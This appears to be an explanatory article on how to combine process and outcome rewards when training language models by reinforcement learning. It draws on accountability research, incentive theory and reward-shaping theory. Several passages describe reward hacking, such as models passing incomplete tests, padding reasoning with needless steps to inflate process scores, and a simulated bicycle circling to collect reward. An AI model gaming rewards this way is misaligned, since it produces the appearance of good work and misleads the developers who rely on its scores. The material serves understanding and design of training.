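# Combining process and outcome evaluation: what human accountability studies suggest for reward signals in AI training

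## Process, outcome and combined evaluation, for people and for models

Organizations judge people by how they work, by the results they get, or by both. Developers have the same options when they train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The score can reward correct answers, sound reasoning, or both. Researchers in psychology, economics and management studied how people are evaluated long before language models existed, which raises the question of how much of their evidence applies to models.

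Suppose a political forecaster has to estimate the probability that a country will test a long-range missile before June. Half of her score depends on how close her probabilities come to what happens, and half on how other forecasters rate the reasoning in her written justifications. The organizers of a ten-month forecasting tournament in 2014 and 2015 graded one group of participants in roughly this way. Now suppose a language model receives a mathematics problem during training and produces several lines of working and an answer. A program compares the answer with the known solution and awards 1 or 0, and a second model scores each step of the working. The developer averages the two scores, and the training algorithm uses the result.

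For both people and models, a single score combines the quality of the process with the quality of the outcome, even though one can be good when the other is bad. For example, a careful forecaster can be wrong through bad luck, and a model can reach the right answer because two of its errors cancel out.

The comparison between evaluating people and evaluating models is only an analogy. A forecaster reads her score, judges whether it is fair and decides how to respond, whereas a training algorithm uses a model's score to adjust the model's parameters directly. Some lessons from people may therefore not apply to models, and each one needs evidence from model training before a developer relies on it.

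### Answering for process, for outcome, or for both

In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, the psychologists Tetlock and Mellers (2011) divide accountability into several choices: who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules, and with what consequences for meeting or missing the standard. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. According to *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, the explanation can concern procedures, performance or outcomes, which is the "for what" in Tetlock and Mellers's list.

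Under process accountability, people answer for how they reached a decision, regardless of the result, while under outcome accountability they answer only for the result. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) illustrates the difference with occupations where people argue about which to use. A school can judge teachers on their lesson plans and the clarity of their delivery, or on their pupils' test scores. An intelligence agency can judge analysts on how rigorously they weigh evidence, or on how often they are right.

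Defenders of process accountability usually argue that employees control their procedures but not their luck, so grading them on results rewards and punishes them for luck. Defenders of outcome accountability usually reply that employees can come to follow procedures mechanically and use the rulebook to excuse poor results, and that people sometimes need pressure to find methods nobody has written down yet.

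Hybrid accountability means answering for both process and outcome under one scheme. According to Patil and colleagues, most accountability systems are evolving hybrids that lean toward one or the other, and the weights shift with the task and the context. Tetlock and Mellers imagine a system for intelligence analysts in which process overrides outcome in some settings, outcome overrides process in others, and the two count equally elsewhere. Two organizations that grade both process and outcome can therefore treat the same piece of work in opposite ways if they combine the grades differently.

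### How a reward changes a language model

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. It writes by repeatedly sampling a token from these probabilities, which depend on the model's parameters, often billions of adjustable numbers. In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies a prompt and the model produces several responses, which differ because the sampling is random. A scoring rule gives each response a reward. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the token choices in high-scoring responses more probable and those in low-scoring responses less so, and repeats this over many prompts. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) presents reinforcement learning as an alternative to training on fixed demonstrations, where a model learns to reproduce solutions someone else wrote.

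Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, give the usual objective, which for a single reward per response is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response, $R$ the reward, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a reference model, typically a frozen copy from before training. The KL term measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. In some recent training runs for reasoning, developers drop the penalty. The objective is then just the expected reward, so developers express most of their intentions through the choice of $R$.

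An outcome reward is a score for the final answer, often 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. For mathematics, a program can compare the answer with a stored solution, and for code, it can run tests. The score can also be fractional. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a reward for code equal to the fraction of tests passed. Outcome rewards are reliable when the checker is trustworthy, as *VeriGate* (2026) observes, but they are sparse. A response thousands of tokens long may receive a single number that doesn't show which part earned it.

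A process reward is a score for the reasoning, either step by step or for the whole chain. Developers can get one in several ways, including by training a process reward model, a separate model that reads the problem and the steps so far and scores the next step. Its training labels come from people or from automated procedures, and Liu and colleagues point out that a label can mean either that the step is correct in itself or that it makes a correct final answer more likely. A false start that the model being scored later corrects would score badly under the first meaning but might score quite well under the second.

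Developers can also use a general-purpose model as a judge. *HaPRL* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to answer questions about large images by zooming in on parts of them. The judge, whose parameters stay fixed during training, compares each search with a record of how a person searched the same image. It gives five scores, including one for whether the views the model obtained support its answer, and the process score is their weighted sum.

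Simple text matching can also produce a process score. In *ConsensusBench*, Yan, Tan and colleagues (2026) collect the intermediate results that several correct solutions to a problem share, about seven per problem on average. The process score is the fraction of those results that appear in a new response.

Any of these scores can differ from what the developer wants, and training optimizes the score. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing the task better. If the tests for a coding problem are incomplete, a program can pass them all and still be wrong. A model can also raise a process score by padding its solution with correct but needless steps. People do similar things. Tetlock and Mellers describe how division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, whose bonuses depended on earnings rising each year, produced steady growth by shifting the timing of shipments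 and paying in advance for services, at a cost to the firm.

### Comparing responses to the same prompt

A raw reward is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the prompt was. Bista remarks that 0.6 may be excellent for a hard theorem and poor for easy arithmetic. Many training methods therefore convert rewards into advantages. An advantage expresses how much better a response scored than other responses to the same prompt. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm from 2024, the advantage of response $i$ is

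$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar r$ the mean reward of the group and $s$ the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model produces four responses to one problem. Response A is correct and well reasoned, with a process score of 0.9. Response B is correct by luck, with a process score of 0.3. Response C reasons well until a slip near the end gives the wrong answer, and scores 0.8 for process. Response D is wrong and muddled, at 0.2. With an outcome reward alone the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training pushes A and B up equally hard and C and D down equally hard. (Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger and shrinks all four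 advantages in proportion.)

If all four responses had been correct, every reward would have equalled the mean and every advantage would have been zero, so the model would have learned nothing from the group. This happens often on easy prompts. *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability that a group of $G$ independent responses contains both successes and failures as $1-q^G-(1-q)^G$, where $q$ is the chance that a response is correct. At $q=0.9$ and a group size of eight, about 43 percent of groups contain only correct responses.

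The formula also means that a process score affects the advantages only through differences within the group. Suppose a developer adds a process score to the outcome score at equal weight, and the process score is nearly the same for every response. If some answers are right and others wrong, the advantages depend almost entirely on the outcome score. If all the answers are right, only the process differences remain, and dividing by the standard deviation scales them up however small they are. For example, process scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.91 give advantages of −1, +1, −1 and +1.

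### Rules for joining two scores

The five main ways to combine process and outcome evaluation treat the four responses differently. The table gives the advantages under each rule.

| Rule | Reward used | A: correct, sound | B: correct, lucky | C: wrong, sound until a late slip | D: wrong, muddled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward alone, for comparison | 1 or 0 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
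| Blend | half process, half outcome | +1.36 | +0.40 | −0.40 | −1.36 |
| Procedure-first gate | outcome, if process is at least 0.5; otherwise 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Outcome-first gate | process, if the answer is correct; otherwise 0 | +1.63 | 0.00 | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| Sequence, first period | process only | +1.15 | −0.82 | +0.82 | −1.15 |
| Sequence, second period | outcome only | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
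| Guidance taught but not scored | outcome only | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

A blend is a weighted sum of a process score and an outcome score. The forecaster judged half on process and half on outcome is evaluated this way. In training, a common version described in *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) weights the average step score by $\lambda$ and correctness by $1-\lambda$. *PRPO* (2026) also describes adding the average process reward to the outcome reward as common practice. Yan and colleagues set the weight at 0.5 by default. The process part can be modest. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the reward for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, added a score for following the required format to the accuracy score. Under any blend, a high score on one part can offset a low score on the other.

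A procedure-first gate removes that possibility by counting results only if the work has met a procedural requirement. Banks use such a gate when they apply risk-adjusted return on capital, a set of guidelines that Charles Sanford developed at Bankers Trust in the mid-1970s. Traders may pursue the highest return within the firm's limits on risk, but Tetlock and Mellers note that a trader who makes "too much money" by breaking those limits can lose the job. Model training often contains a simpler gate that nobody designed as one. If a response contains correct reasoning but presents its answer in the wrong format, the matching program does not recognize the answer and the response receives no reward.

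An outcome-first gate reverses the order, counting process quality only if the result is correct. Chen and colleagues multiply the outcome reward, which is 0 or 1, by the process score, so a wrong answer gets zero however good the search was, and correct answers rank by the quality of the search. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) applies the same rule to written reasoning, using a judge that scores a solution only after a checker has confirmed the answer. Similarly, a sales manager might review working methods only among staff who had met their targets.

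Yan and colleagues also try a rule outside the five, in which a response receives the higher of its outcome reward and its process score. The process score then affects the reward only when the answer is wrong. For the four responses above, the rewards become 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.2. The advantage of response C rises to +0.15, so training would make that wrong answer slightly more likely.

In a sequence, process and outcome evaluation apply in successive periods. For example, a supervisor might check an apprentice's technique for the first year and only the finished work after that. One training scheme in *ConsensusBench* works this way. During the first pass through the training problems, the model receives only the process score and does not have to produce a final answer. After that, it receives only the outcome reward.

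The remaining option is to teach a good process but leave it out of the score. A forecaster can take a course on finding base rates and updating estimates, and then be judged only on accuracy. This is still outcome accountability, because nobody grades her on whether she applied the course. Similarly, a model can be trained on worked examples first and with an outcome reward afterwards. Chen and colleagues include this arrangement as a comparison. Their models first learn to use the zoom tool from recorded searches, and then train on a reward for correct answers, during which they may keep searching in the demonstrated way or move away from it.

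## What incentive theory says about adding a second measure

An employer who cannot see how hard someone works can pay for results, but results also depend on luck. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which the principal wants work done and the agent chooses how much effort to put in. Since the 1970s they have worked out when the principal gains from a second measure, such as a supervisor's report, and how heavily to weight it. Researchers in reinforcement learning later proved a related theorem about which extra rewards a developer can add during a task without changing which behaviour scores best.

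### When a second measure is worth using

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, proved that a further measure is worth using if and only if it gives evidence about effort that the outcome does not. Economists call this the informativeness principle, and *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) reports that they consider it the most robust result in the field.

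The agent in Holmstrom's model dislikes both effort and risk. If a principal who is indifferent to risk could observe effort, she would pay a fixed wage for the right amount of it and bear all the risk herself. When she sees only the result, she has to let pay vary with the result, which exposes the agent to risk.

In Holmstrom's example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine runs, on average, before it breaks down, and the owner's return equals the running time $x$. With Holmstrom's numbers, an owner who could observe effort would pay a flat 1/4 for an effort of 1. An owner who sees only the running time does best by paying $(1/4+x/2)^2$, and the repairman then chooses an effort of 1/2. A welfare measure that combines both parties' gains falls from 3/4 to 9/16.

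Now let the owner observe a second measure $y$ as well. If she is indifferent to risk, the best pay rule $s(x,y)$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{U'(s(x,y))}=\lambda+\mu\,\frac{f_a(x,y,a)}{f(x,y,a)}$$

where $U$ is the agent's utility from money, $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are positive constants, $f$ is the probability density of observing $x$ and $y$ at effort $a$, and $f_a$ is the rate at which that density changes with effort. The ratio is positive for observations that extra effort makes more likely, so the agent earns more when the observations look like the product of effort. The second measure belongs in the contract if the ratio changes with $y$ when $x$ stays the same. It is useless if $f(x,y,a)$ splits into one factor that depends on $x$ and $y$ but not on effort, and another that depends on $x$ and effort but not on $y$. Statisticians would then call $x$ a sufficient statistic for effort.

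A measure can pass this test without responding to effort. Suppose the machine can also fail because of a component that the repairman does not control, and the owner can find out which component failed. The best contract then pays the repairman more, for the same running time, if the fault was outside his control. In the example, he gets extra credit equal to the average running time that his own components would have had. Holmstrom similarly argues that if a natural disaster destroys the crop, farm workers who share in the harvest shouldn't bear the loss beyond their ordinary share of the risk, because the harvest then contains no evidence about their work.

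The principle holds however noisy the second measure is. Noise in pay hurts an agent who dislikes risk, but the risk from independent noise is proportional to the square of the measure's weight, while the incentive from a small weight is proportional to the weight itself. A small enough weight therefore does more good than harm.

Holmstrom's principle assumes that the measure costs nothing to collect and administer, and it does not establish how much the measure is worth. If the employer uses only simple contracts, such as linear ones, an informative measure may not improve any of them. This matters for blends of process and outcome scores, which are linear. For example, a process score might be informative only after a failure, but a weighted sum gives it the same weight after a success. Holmstrom's proof also compares the agent's chosen effort only with slightly higher or lower levels.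 *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* supplies a condition for cases where the agent may be tempted to cut effort by much more.

### Choosing the weights when both measures are noisy

Banker and Datar showed in 1989 that, in a linear contract, each measure's weight should depend on its sensitivity (how strongly it responds to effort) and its precision (one divided by the variance of its noise). When the noise in the two measures is independent, each weight is proportional to sensitivity times precision.

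Suppose a result and a process score both rise by one unit when effort rises by one unit. The noise has variance 4 in the result and 1 in the process score. Precision, the inverse of variance, is 1/4 for the result and 1 for the process score, so the process score gets four times the weight. If the process score responded half as strongly to effort, it would get twice the weight of the result.

The reason is easiest to see in the linear model from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991). The agent values a contract at its expected pay, minus the cost of effort, minus $\tfrac{1}{2}r$ times the variance of pay, where $r$ measures dislike of risk. If the weights on the two measures are $a$ and $b$, an extra unit of effort raises expected pay by $a+b$, so the agent's effort depends only on the sum. The variance of pay, $4a^2+b^2$, depends on how the employer divides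 that sum. With $a+b=1$, the best division is $a=1/5$ and $b=4/5$, which minimizes the variance.

The table compares four divisions. Its last column shows the effort that results when the employer also chooses the best overall strength of pay. The calculation assumes that $r$ is 1, a unit of effort is worth 1 to the employer, and effort $e$ costs the agent $e^2/2$. If the employer could observe effort directly, she would ask for an effort of 1.

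| Weight on result | Weight on process score | Variance of pay | Effort at the best overall strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.00 | 0.20 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.25 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1/5 | 4/5 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

The less risk the contract carries, the more strongly the employer can reward effort. Weighting the two measures equally does worse here than using the process score alone, even though both are informative. An organization that weights them equally because it seems fair may lose much of the second measure's potential benefit.

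All of this depends on the agent's dislike of risk. With $r=0$, every row of the table leads to an effort of 1, because variance no longer matters to the agent. Harris and Raviv (1979) proved that monitoring an agent's actions brings no gain when the agent is risk-neutral, meaning indifferent between a gamble and its average payoff. The principal can let the agent keep the whole return in exchange for a fixed fee. The argument for weighting by noise therefore applies to language models only if something in training makes noise harmful in a similar way.

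### Scores that useless activity can raise

In the example so far, the only way to raise the process score is to work harder. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes how his research moved from such narrow models toward ones in which employees have several tasks, so that pay also affects how they divide their attention.

Holmstrom and Milgrom take the example of paying teachers for their pupils' test scores. Suppose tests capture basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, and teachers would put some effort into both without any bonus. Let a unit of basic teaching be worth $B_1$ and a unit of the untested kind $B_2$, and suppose each extra unit of basic teaching displaces $d$ units of the other. If risk doesn't matter, their formula for the best bonus rate reduces to

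$$\alpha=B_1-d\,B_2$$

If both kinds of teaching are worth 1 and each extra unit of basic teaching displaces half a unit of the other, the bonus should be 0.5. If each extra unit displaces a whole unit, the bonus should be zero, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly. If the two kinds of teaching support each other, $d$ is negative and the bonus should be higher than $B_1$.

They also prove a starker result about home repairs. A contractor divides his attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and workmanship and courtesy, which she cannot. He will work some hours without a bonus, and the job is worth nothing if he ignores workmanship and courtesy. With a flat fee, he divides those hours as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for finishing on time moves all his attention to that goal, so the best linear contract has no bonus. This is true even if the contractor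 is risk-neutral, which makes distortion a more general concern than noise.

Some activities raise a measure and have no other effect. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina who in 1989 gave her students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. They write that when manipulation wastes resources, the employer should balance that waste against the incentive for real work. They add that manipulation can affect the best contract in exactly the same way as noise.

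Suppose the agent in the earlier example can also raise the process score by padding, such as writing up checks that nobody needed. Let $m$ units of padding take effort equal to $m^2/(2k)$, so padding is easier when $k$ is larger. With weight $b$ on the process score, the agent pads until $m=kb$, which wastes $kb^2/2$. This loss has the same form as the loss from noise. With $r=1$, the process score therefore behaves as if its variance were $1+k$, and its best weight relative to the result falls from 4 to $4/(1+k)$. The best weights are equal at $k=3$, and at $k=7$ the process score's best weight is half that of the result.

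If the agent is risk-neutral and can pad the process score even a little, there is no case for using that score, since rewarding the result alone can supply the full incentive without any waste. But rewarding results also causes waste if the agent can fake them. A developer whose coding tests are easy to game therefore has a reason to put some weight on process, even if noise does no harm.

Another remedy is to restrict the unwanted activity. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that an employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by making its alternatives less attractive, and that firms use constraints extensively when performance is hard to assess. For example, a rule against private sales calls during working hours protects work that the employer can't measure for a bonus.

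### Agents who know more than their evaluators

Process evaluation also assumes that the evaluator knows what a good process is. Raith (2008), in *Specific knowledge and performance measurement*, studies an agent who knows things about the consequences of his actions that the principal does not. Paying the agent for his actions exposes him to the least risk, but he is encouraged to use his knowledge efficiently only if his pay depends on results. Raith finds that, in general, the best contract pays for both.

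A salesperson has ten hours to spend on two customers, only one of whom is ready to buy. She knows which one, but her manager doesn't. If the manager pays her to spend five hours with each customer, she wastes half her time but earns a guaranteed income. If he pays a commission, she spends all ten hours on the customer who is ready to buy and bears the risk that the sale falls through.

Paying for results loses its advantage if the agent's beliefs are wrong. In *Different Strokes for Different Folks*, Mohanan, Donato and colleagues (2019) model health care providers who choose between treatments, where less skilled providers misjudge how well each treatment works. If the health authority pays providers for following its guidelines, they all make the same choices, so the accuracy of their beliefs makes no difference. If it pays for health outcomes, each provider acts on their own beliefs.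 Their field experiment in India fits this model, since providers with advanced qualifications did better than others when paid for outcomes but not when paid for following guidelines.

For model training, the corresponding question is whether the judge of the reasoning knows more than the model. Scoring each step could help a weak model correct its mistakes, but it could also hold back a strong model that has found a method the judge does not recognize.

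### Step rewards that cancel out

In reinforcement learning, extra rewards for progress can help when the main reward comes only at the end of a long task, but they can also change which behaviour earns the most reward. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, cites a 1998 experiment in which a simulated bicycle earned a reward for driving toward a goal but no penalty for driving away. It drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near its starting point.

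Klassen gives an example with a reward of 100 at the goal and a penalty of 1 per move. If the developer adds 3 for each move toward the goal, a move forward earns 2 and a move back loses 1. Moving forward and then back therefore earns 1, and an agent with no time limit can repeat this until it has earned more than the goal is worth.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add rewards without creating such problems. The developer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state $s$ that the system can be in. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns the extra reward

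$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor, at most 1, that reduces the value of later rewards. The theorem states that a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, is optimal with these extra rewards if and only if it is optimal without them. This method is called potential-based shaping.

To see why, set $\gamma=1$ and add up the extra rewards over three steps:

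$$[\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)]+[\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)]+[\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)]=\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the last and the first remain. With discounting, the extra reward at step $t$ counts $\gamma^t$ times, and over $T$ steps the sum is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

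The terminal condition requires the potential to be zero in every state where the task ends. The first term on the right then disappears, leaving a total of $-\Phi(s_0)$. The system cannot affect this number because the starting state is fixed before it acts. The added reward therefore shifts each policy's expected total reward from that state by the same amount, and their ranking does not change. For a language model, this also holds if the objective includes the KL penalty, since the total reward for every response to a prompt shifts by the same constant.

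The undiscounted extra rewards sum to zero around any cycle (Brown University lecture slides, 2024). In Klassen's example, the agent would gain 3 for moving forward and lose 3 for moving back, so its net reward for a round trip would be the ordinary −2. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which studies a locomotion task, contrasts shaping, which rewards improvement in the potential, with a direct bonus that rewards its current level.

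Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that any extra reward without this form changes the optimal policy in at least one task. The course notes *Reward Shaping* stress that this converse depends on an assumption about how states can follow one another. A developer who knows more about the particular task may find other safe bonuses. The notes also point out that by 1975 Porteus had already described reward transformations that preserve the optimal policy.

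The theorem leaves the choice of potential open. Klassen suggests approximating the best reward still obtainable from each state, which for a mathematics problem would be something like the chance that the solution so far leads to a correct answer. Suppose that chance starts at 0.5, rises to 0.7 and then 0.8, and drops to 0.1 after a mistake, and the final answer is wrong. The extra rewards are +0.2, +0.1, −0.7 and, at the end, −0.1. The −0.7 marks the step where the solution went wrong, and the extra rewards sum to −0.5, the same shaping total that a correct solution to the same problem would receive.

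This only helps if the training algorithm credits steps separately. When an algorithm such as GRPO uses one total reward per response, subtracting the group's mean removes the constant, so the advantages would be the same as with the outcome reward alone.

### A wrong answer that earns more than a correct one

A common-sense reward for mathematics might give 1 for a correct answer and 0.2 for each step that a judge approves. A correct answer with three approved steps then earns 1.6, while a wrong answer with ten approved steps earns 2.0. If these were the only two responses in a group, GRPO would give the correct one an advantage of −1 and the wrong one +1.

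Shaping differs from the plain bonus only in its terminal condition, which sets the potential to zero once the response has ended. Until then, the potential is 0.2 times the number of approved steps so far. Each approved step still adds 0.2 when the model writes it, but finishing the response subtracts the accumulated total, which is 0.6 for the short response and 2.0 for the long one. The short response therefore ends with a total reward of 1, and the long one with 0.

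An outcome-first gate removes the step bonus only from wrong answers. The table assumes that a correct answer scores 1 plus its step bonus.

| Rule | Correct, 3 approved steps | Correct, 10 approved steps | Wrong, 10 approved steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward alone | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.2 per approved step added | 1.6 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Potential-based shaping | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Outcome-first gate | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

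If the developer instead multiplied the step bonus by the outcome reward, the gated rewards would be 0.6, 2.0 and 0. The wrong answer comes last either way, but with gating a model can still earn more by stretching a correct three-step solution to ten steps. Shaping removes that incentive too, but it also removes any lasting preference for well-reasoned correct answers over lucky ones, which may be why the developer wanted a process score.

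Adding up the step scores causes part of the problem. If the process score is instead an average between 0 and 1, with weight $\lambda$ in the blend, a wrong answer earns at most $\lambda$ and a correct one earns at least $1-\lambda$, so every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one as long as $\lambda$ is below one half.

### Predictions for blends and gates

The noise argument supports a blend when results depend heavily on luck, the process score is hard to inflate and the person or system being evaluated is made worse off by risk. The weight on process should rise with the noise in the results. Under the multitask argument, a good weight may stop being good during training. If a model learns easier ways to get high scores from the judge, $k$ rises and the weight on process should fall, but most blends keep it fixed. Raith's result implies that the drawbacks of a blend are greatest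 where the agent knows more than the evaluator. By the shaping theorem, a blend can change which response is best unless the process terms cancel.

A procedure-first gate resembles what Holmstrom calls a forcing contract, which penalizes the wrong action directly and works perfectly if the principal can observe actions. He also shows that dividing an informative measure into two categories can be enough to improve a contract, and offers this as a reason why such contracts are common. So a pass-or-fail requirement should work well when violations are easy to detect and rarely help with the task, as with a trader's risk limits. It should do badly when good work can take forms that the rule's writers did not anticipate, because a gate gives such work no reward, while a blend only reduces its reward.

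Holmstrom describes a system in which the principal pays to inspect the second measure only when the result is sufficiently bad, which saves money and still gives useful evidence. An outcome-first gate does the opposite, using the second measure only when the result is good. That makes sense if the main worry is undeserved success, such as a correct guess on a multiple-choice question, but it ignores any evidence the process score could provide of undeserved failure. In model training, the gate should keep wrong answers from outscoring correct ones on style. However, it gives the model no guidance on problems where every response is wrong, and the model can still gain reward by padding correct answers if the process score rewards length.

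## Laboratory experiments on people who answer for both process and outcome

Psychologists have mostly studied evaluation as a social pressure, whereas economists model it as a rule for paying people. In a typical psychology experiment, people make a series of judgments in a single session. The researchers warn one group that they will have to justify their methods and another that only their accuracy will count. Few of these experiments include a group that must answer for both, so much of the evidence on this hybrid accountability is inferred from the effects of each demand alone.

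### The case for asking about methods

The early results mostly favoured process accountability. In their 2014 review, Patil and colleagues cite Simonson and Staw (1992), who found that process accountability reduced people's tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action because of what they had already spent. In Brtek and Motowidlo (2002), participants watched recorded job interviews and predicted how well the candidates would perform. Those who had to justify their procedure worked more systematically and predicted more accurately than those who had to justify their results.

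Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) had participants assess potential jurors for a fictional court case. Those who expected to explain their method (process accountability) used more of the information about each person, but this helped only when the information was relevant to the case. Process accountability did not raise overall accuracy in either experiment. It improved calibration in the first, bringing stated probabilities closer to actual frequencies, and improved how well participants told the cases apart in the second.

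Process accountability may also discourage people from serving themselves at someone else's expense. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* describes an experiment by Pitesa and Thau in which participants made simulated investments for a client. Some risky choices were likely to make money for the participant but lose money for the client. Participants made more of these choices when they expected to explain the outcome, and fewer when they expected to explain how they had decided.

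People judged on their method still react to results. In an investment experiment by Markman and Tetlock, participants who answered for their decision process invested less in options that had nearly failed, and more in ones that had nearly succeeded, than participants who answered only for results. This is sensible only if a near failure or near success helps predict how the next investment will do, rather than being just luck.

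Psychologists have offered two main explanations for the advantage of process accountability. The first is that pressure for results may raise stress enough to make thinking rigid, whereas people who answer for their methods feel safe as long as those methods are defensible. The second is that people who answer for outcomes know they must be accurate but get no guidance on how to do it.

Patil and colleagues suggest an explanation that gives process accountability less credit. Participants under process accountability usually expected an interview about their thinking, which may have made them feel like valued contributors. Participants under outcome accountability were often only offered a bonus for accuracy. The two groups may therefore have differed in how respectfully they were treated as well as in what they were accountable for.

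The reviewers also note that the researchers deliberately left participants unsure what the evaluator considered a good method. People in that position tend to think carefully because they have to prepare for any objection. Employees, however, usually know which procedure their manager prefers and can satisfy the manager by following it, whether or not it works. The reviewers expect process accountability to encourage conformity in that case.

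### When features add up and when they interact

*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) challenged the view that process accountability is always better than outcome accountability. Process accountability improved judgment when the features of an object had separate effects that added up, but not when the effect of one feature depended on the others.

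De Langhe describes the three experiments in full in his doctoral dissertation, *Contingencies*. In the first, 131 undergraduates learned to predict how popular mobile phones would be with elderly customers. The phones differed in colour, shape and number of buttons. In each of 120 rounds, a student saw a phone, predicted its popularity on a scale from 0 to 8 and then learned the actual score.

Some students expected an interview about how they had made their predictions and a grade for the quality of their justification. The others expected a grade for accuracy alone. To raise the stakes, the researchers asked everyone for signed permission to share their grades with other participants and instructors.

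For about half the students in each group, popularity followed an additive formula:

$$P=1+3C_1+2C_2+C_3+\text{noise}$$

Each $C$ is 1 if the phone has a particular version of a feature and 0 if it has the other version. For the remaining students, the researchers put the additive score, without its noise, through a second formula:

$$P'=7-\tfrac{2}{3}(P-4)^2+\text{noise}$$

Phones in the middle of the original scale became the most popular. The table shows the effect of the first feature under each formula, without the noise.

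| Other features present | Additive task: popularity without and with feature 1 | Interacting task: popularity without and with feature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 and 4 | 1.0 and 7.0 |
| Feature 3 only | 2 and 5 | 4.3 and 6.3 |
| Feature 2 only | 3 and 6 | 6.3 and 4.3 |
| Both | 4 and 7 | 7.0 and 1.0 |

In the additive task, feature 1 always adds 3 points. In the interacting task, it adds 6 points to a phone with neither of the other features and removes 6 from a phone with both, and its average effect is zero. The same is true of features 2 and 3, so a student will learn nothing useful by trying to work out whether blue phones are generally more popular than red ones.

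Students who answered for their process made smaller errors on the additive task than those who answered for accuracy, by roughly 0.7 standard deviations. The two groups did not differ significantly on the interacting task. The second experiment, with 87 students, produced the same pattern, with an advantage of about 0.6 standard deviations on the additive task. The third, with 86 students, used only an additive task, this time with four features, and the advantage was again about 0.6 standard deviations.

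De Langhe and his co-authors explain the pattern by distinguishing two ways of making such predictions. In cue abstraction, a person estimates the effect of each feature separately and adds the effects together. In exemplar memory, the person recalls similar phones and bases the prediction on how popular those were. Exemplar memory can work on both tasks, but cue abstraction works only when the features' effects are additive. The researchers argue that process accountability encourages cue abstraction and leaves exemplar memory unchanged.

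Some of the evidence for this is indirect. Students accountable for their process reported thinking more carefully and systematically on both tasks, but such thinking was associated with smaller errors only on the additive task. In the second experiment, process accountability helped students who scored low on a test of abstract reasoning but made no difference to high scorers, possibly because it prompted low scorers to do what high scorers already did.

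The third experiment tested the explanation more directly. The researchers fitted a mathematical model of each strategy to each student's predictions, then checked how well each model predicted the student's answers for phones that had not appeared in training. Among students who did not see themselves as analytical thinkers, the cue-abstraction model fitted better under process accountability. The fit of the exemplar model did not depend on accountability. Across all students, the difference in the cue-abstraction model's fit was not significant, so the direct evidence for the explanation comes mainly from those who did not see themselves as analytical.

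The result for the interacting task is also weaker than it looks, because hardly anyone learned that task well. The typical error, averaged over all 120 rounds, was 2.35 points. A student who gave the average popularity for every phone would have had an error of about 2.3 to 2.6 points, depending on how much the noise contributed. Errors fell over the session, but both groups were on average so close to that error that we can't learn much from the experiment about which kind of accountability is better for complex tasks.

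Some later summaries present the finding as more symmetrical than it was. Patil and colleagues, for example, write that outcome accountability improved performance on the interacting task, but De Langhe reports no significant difference in either experiment that included that task. None of the three experiments had a group without accountability, so the gap on the additive task could mean that process accountability helped, that outcome accountability did harm, or both.

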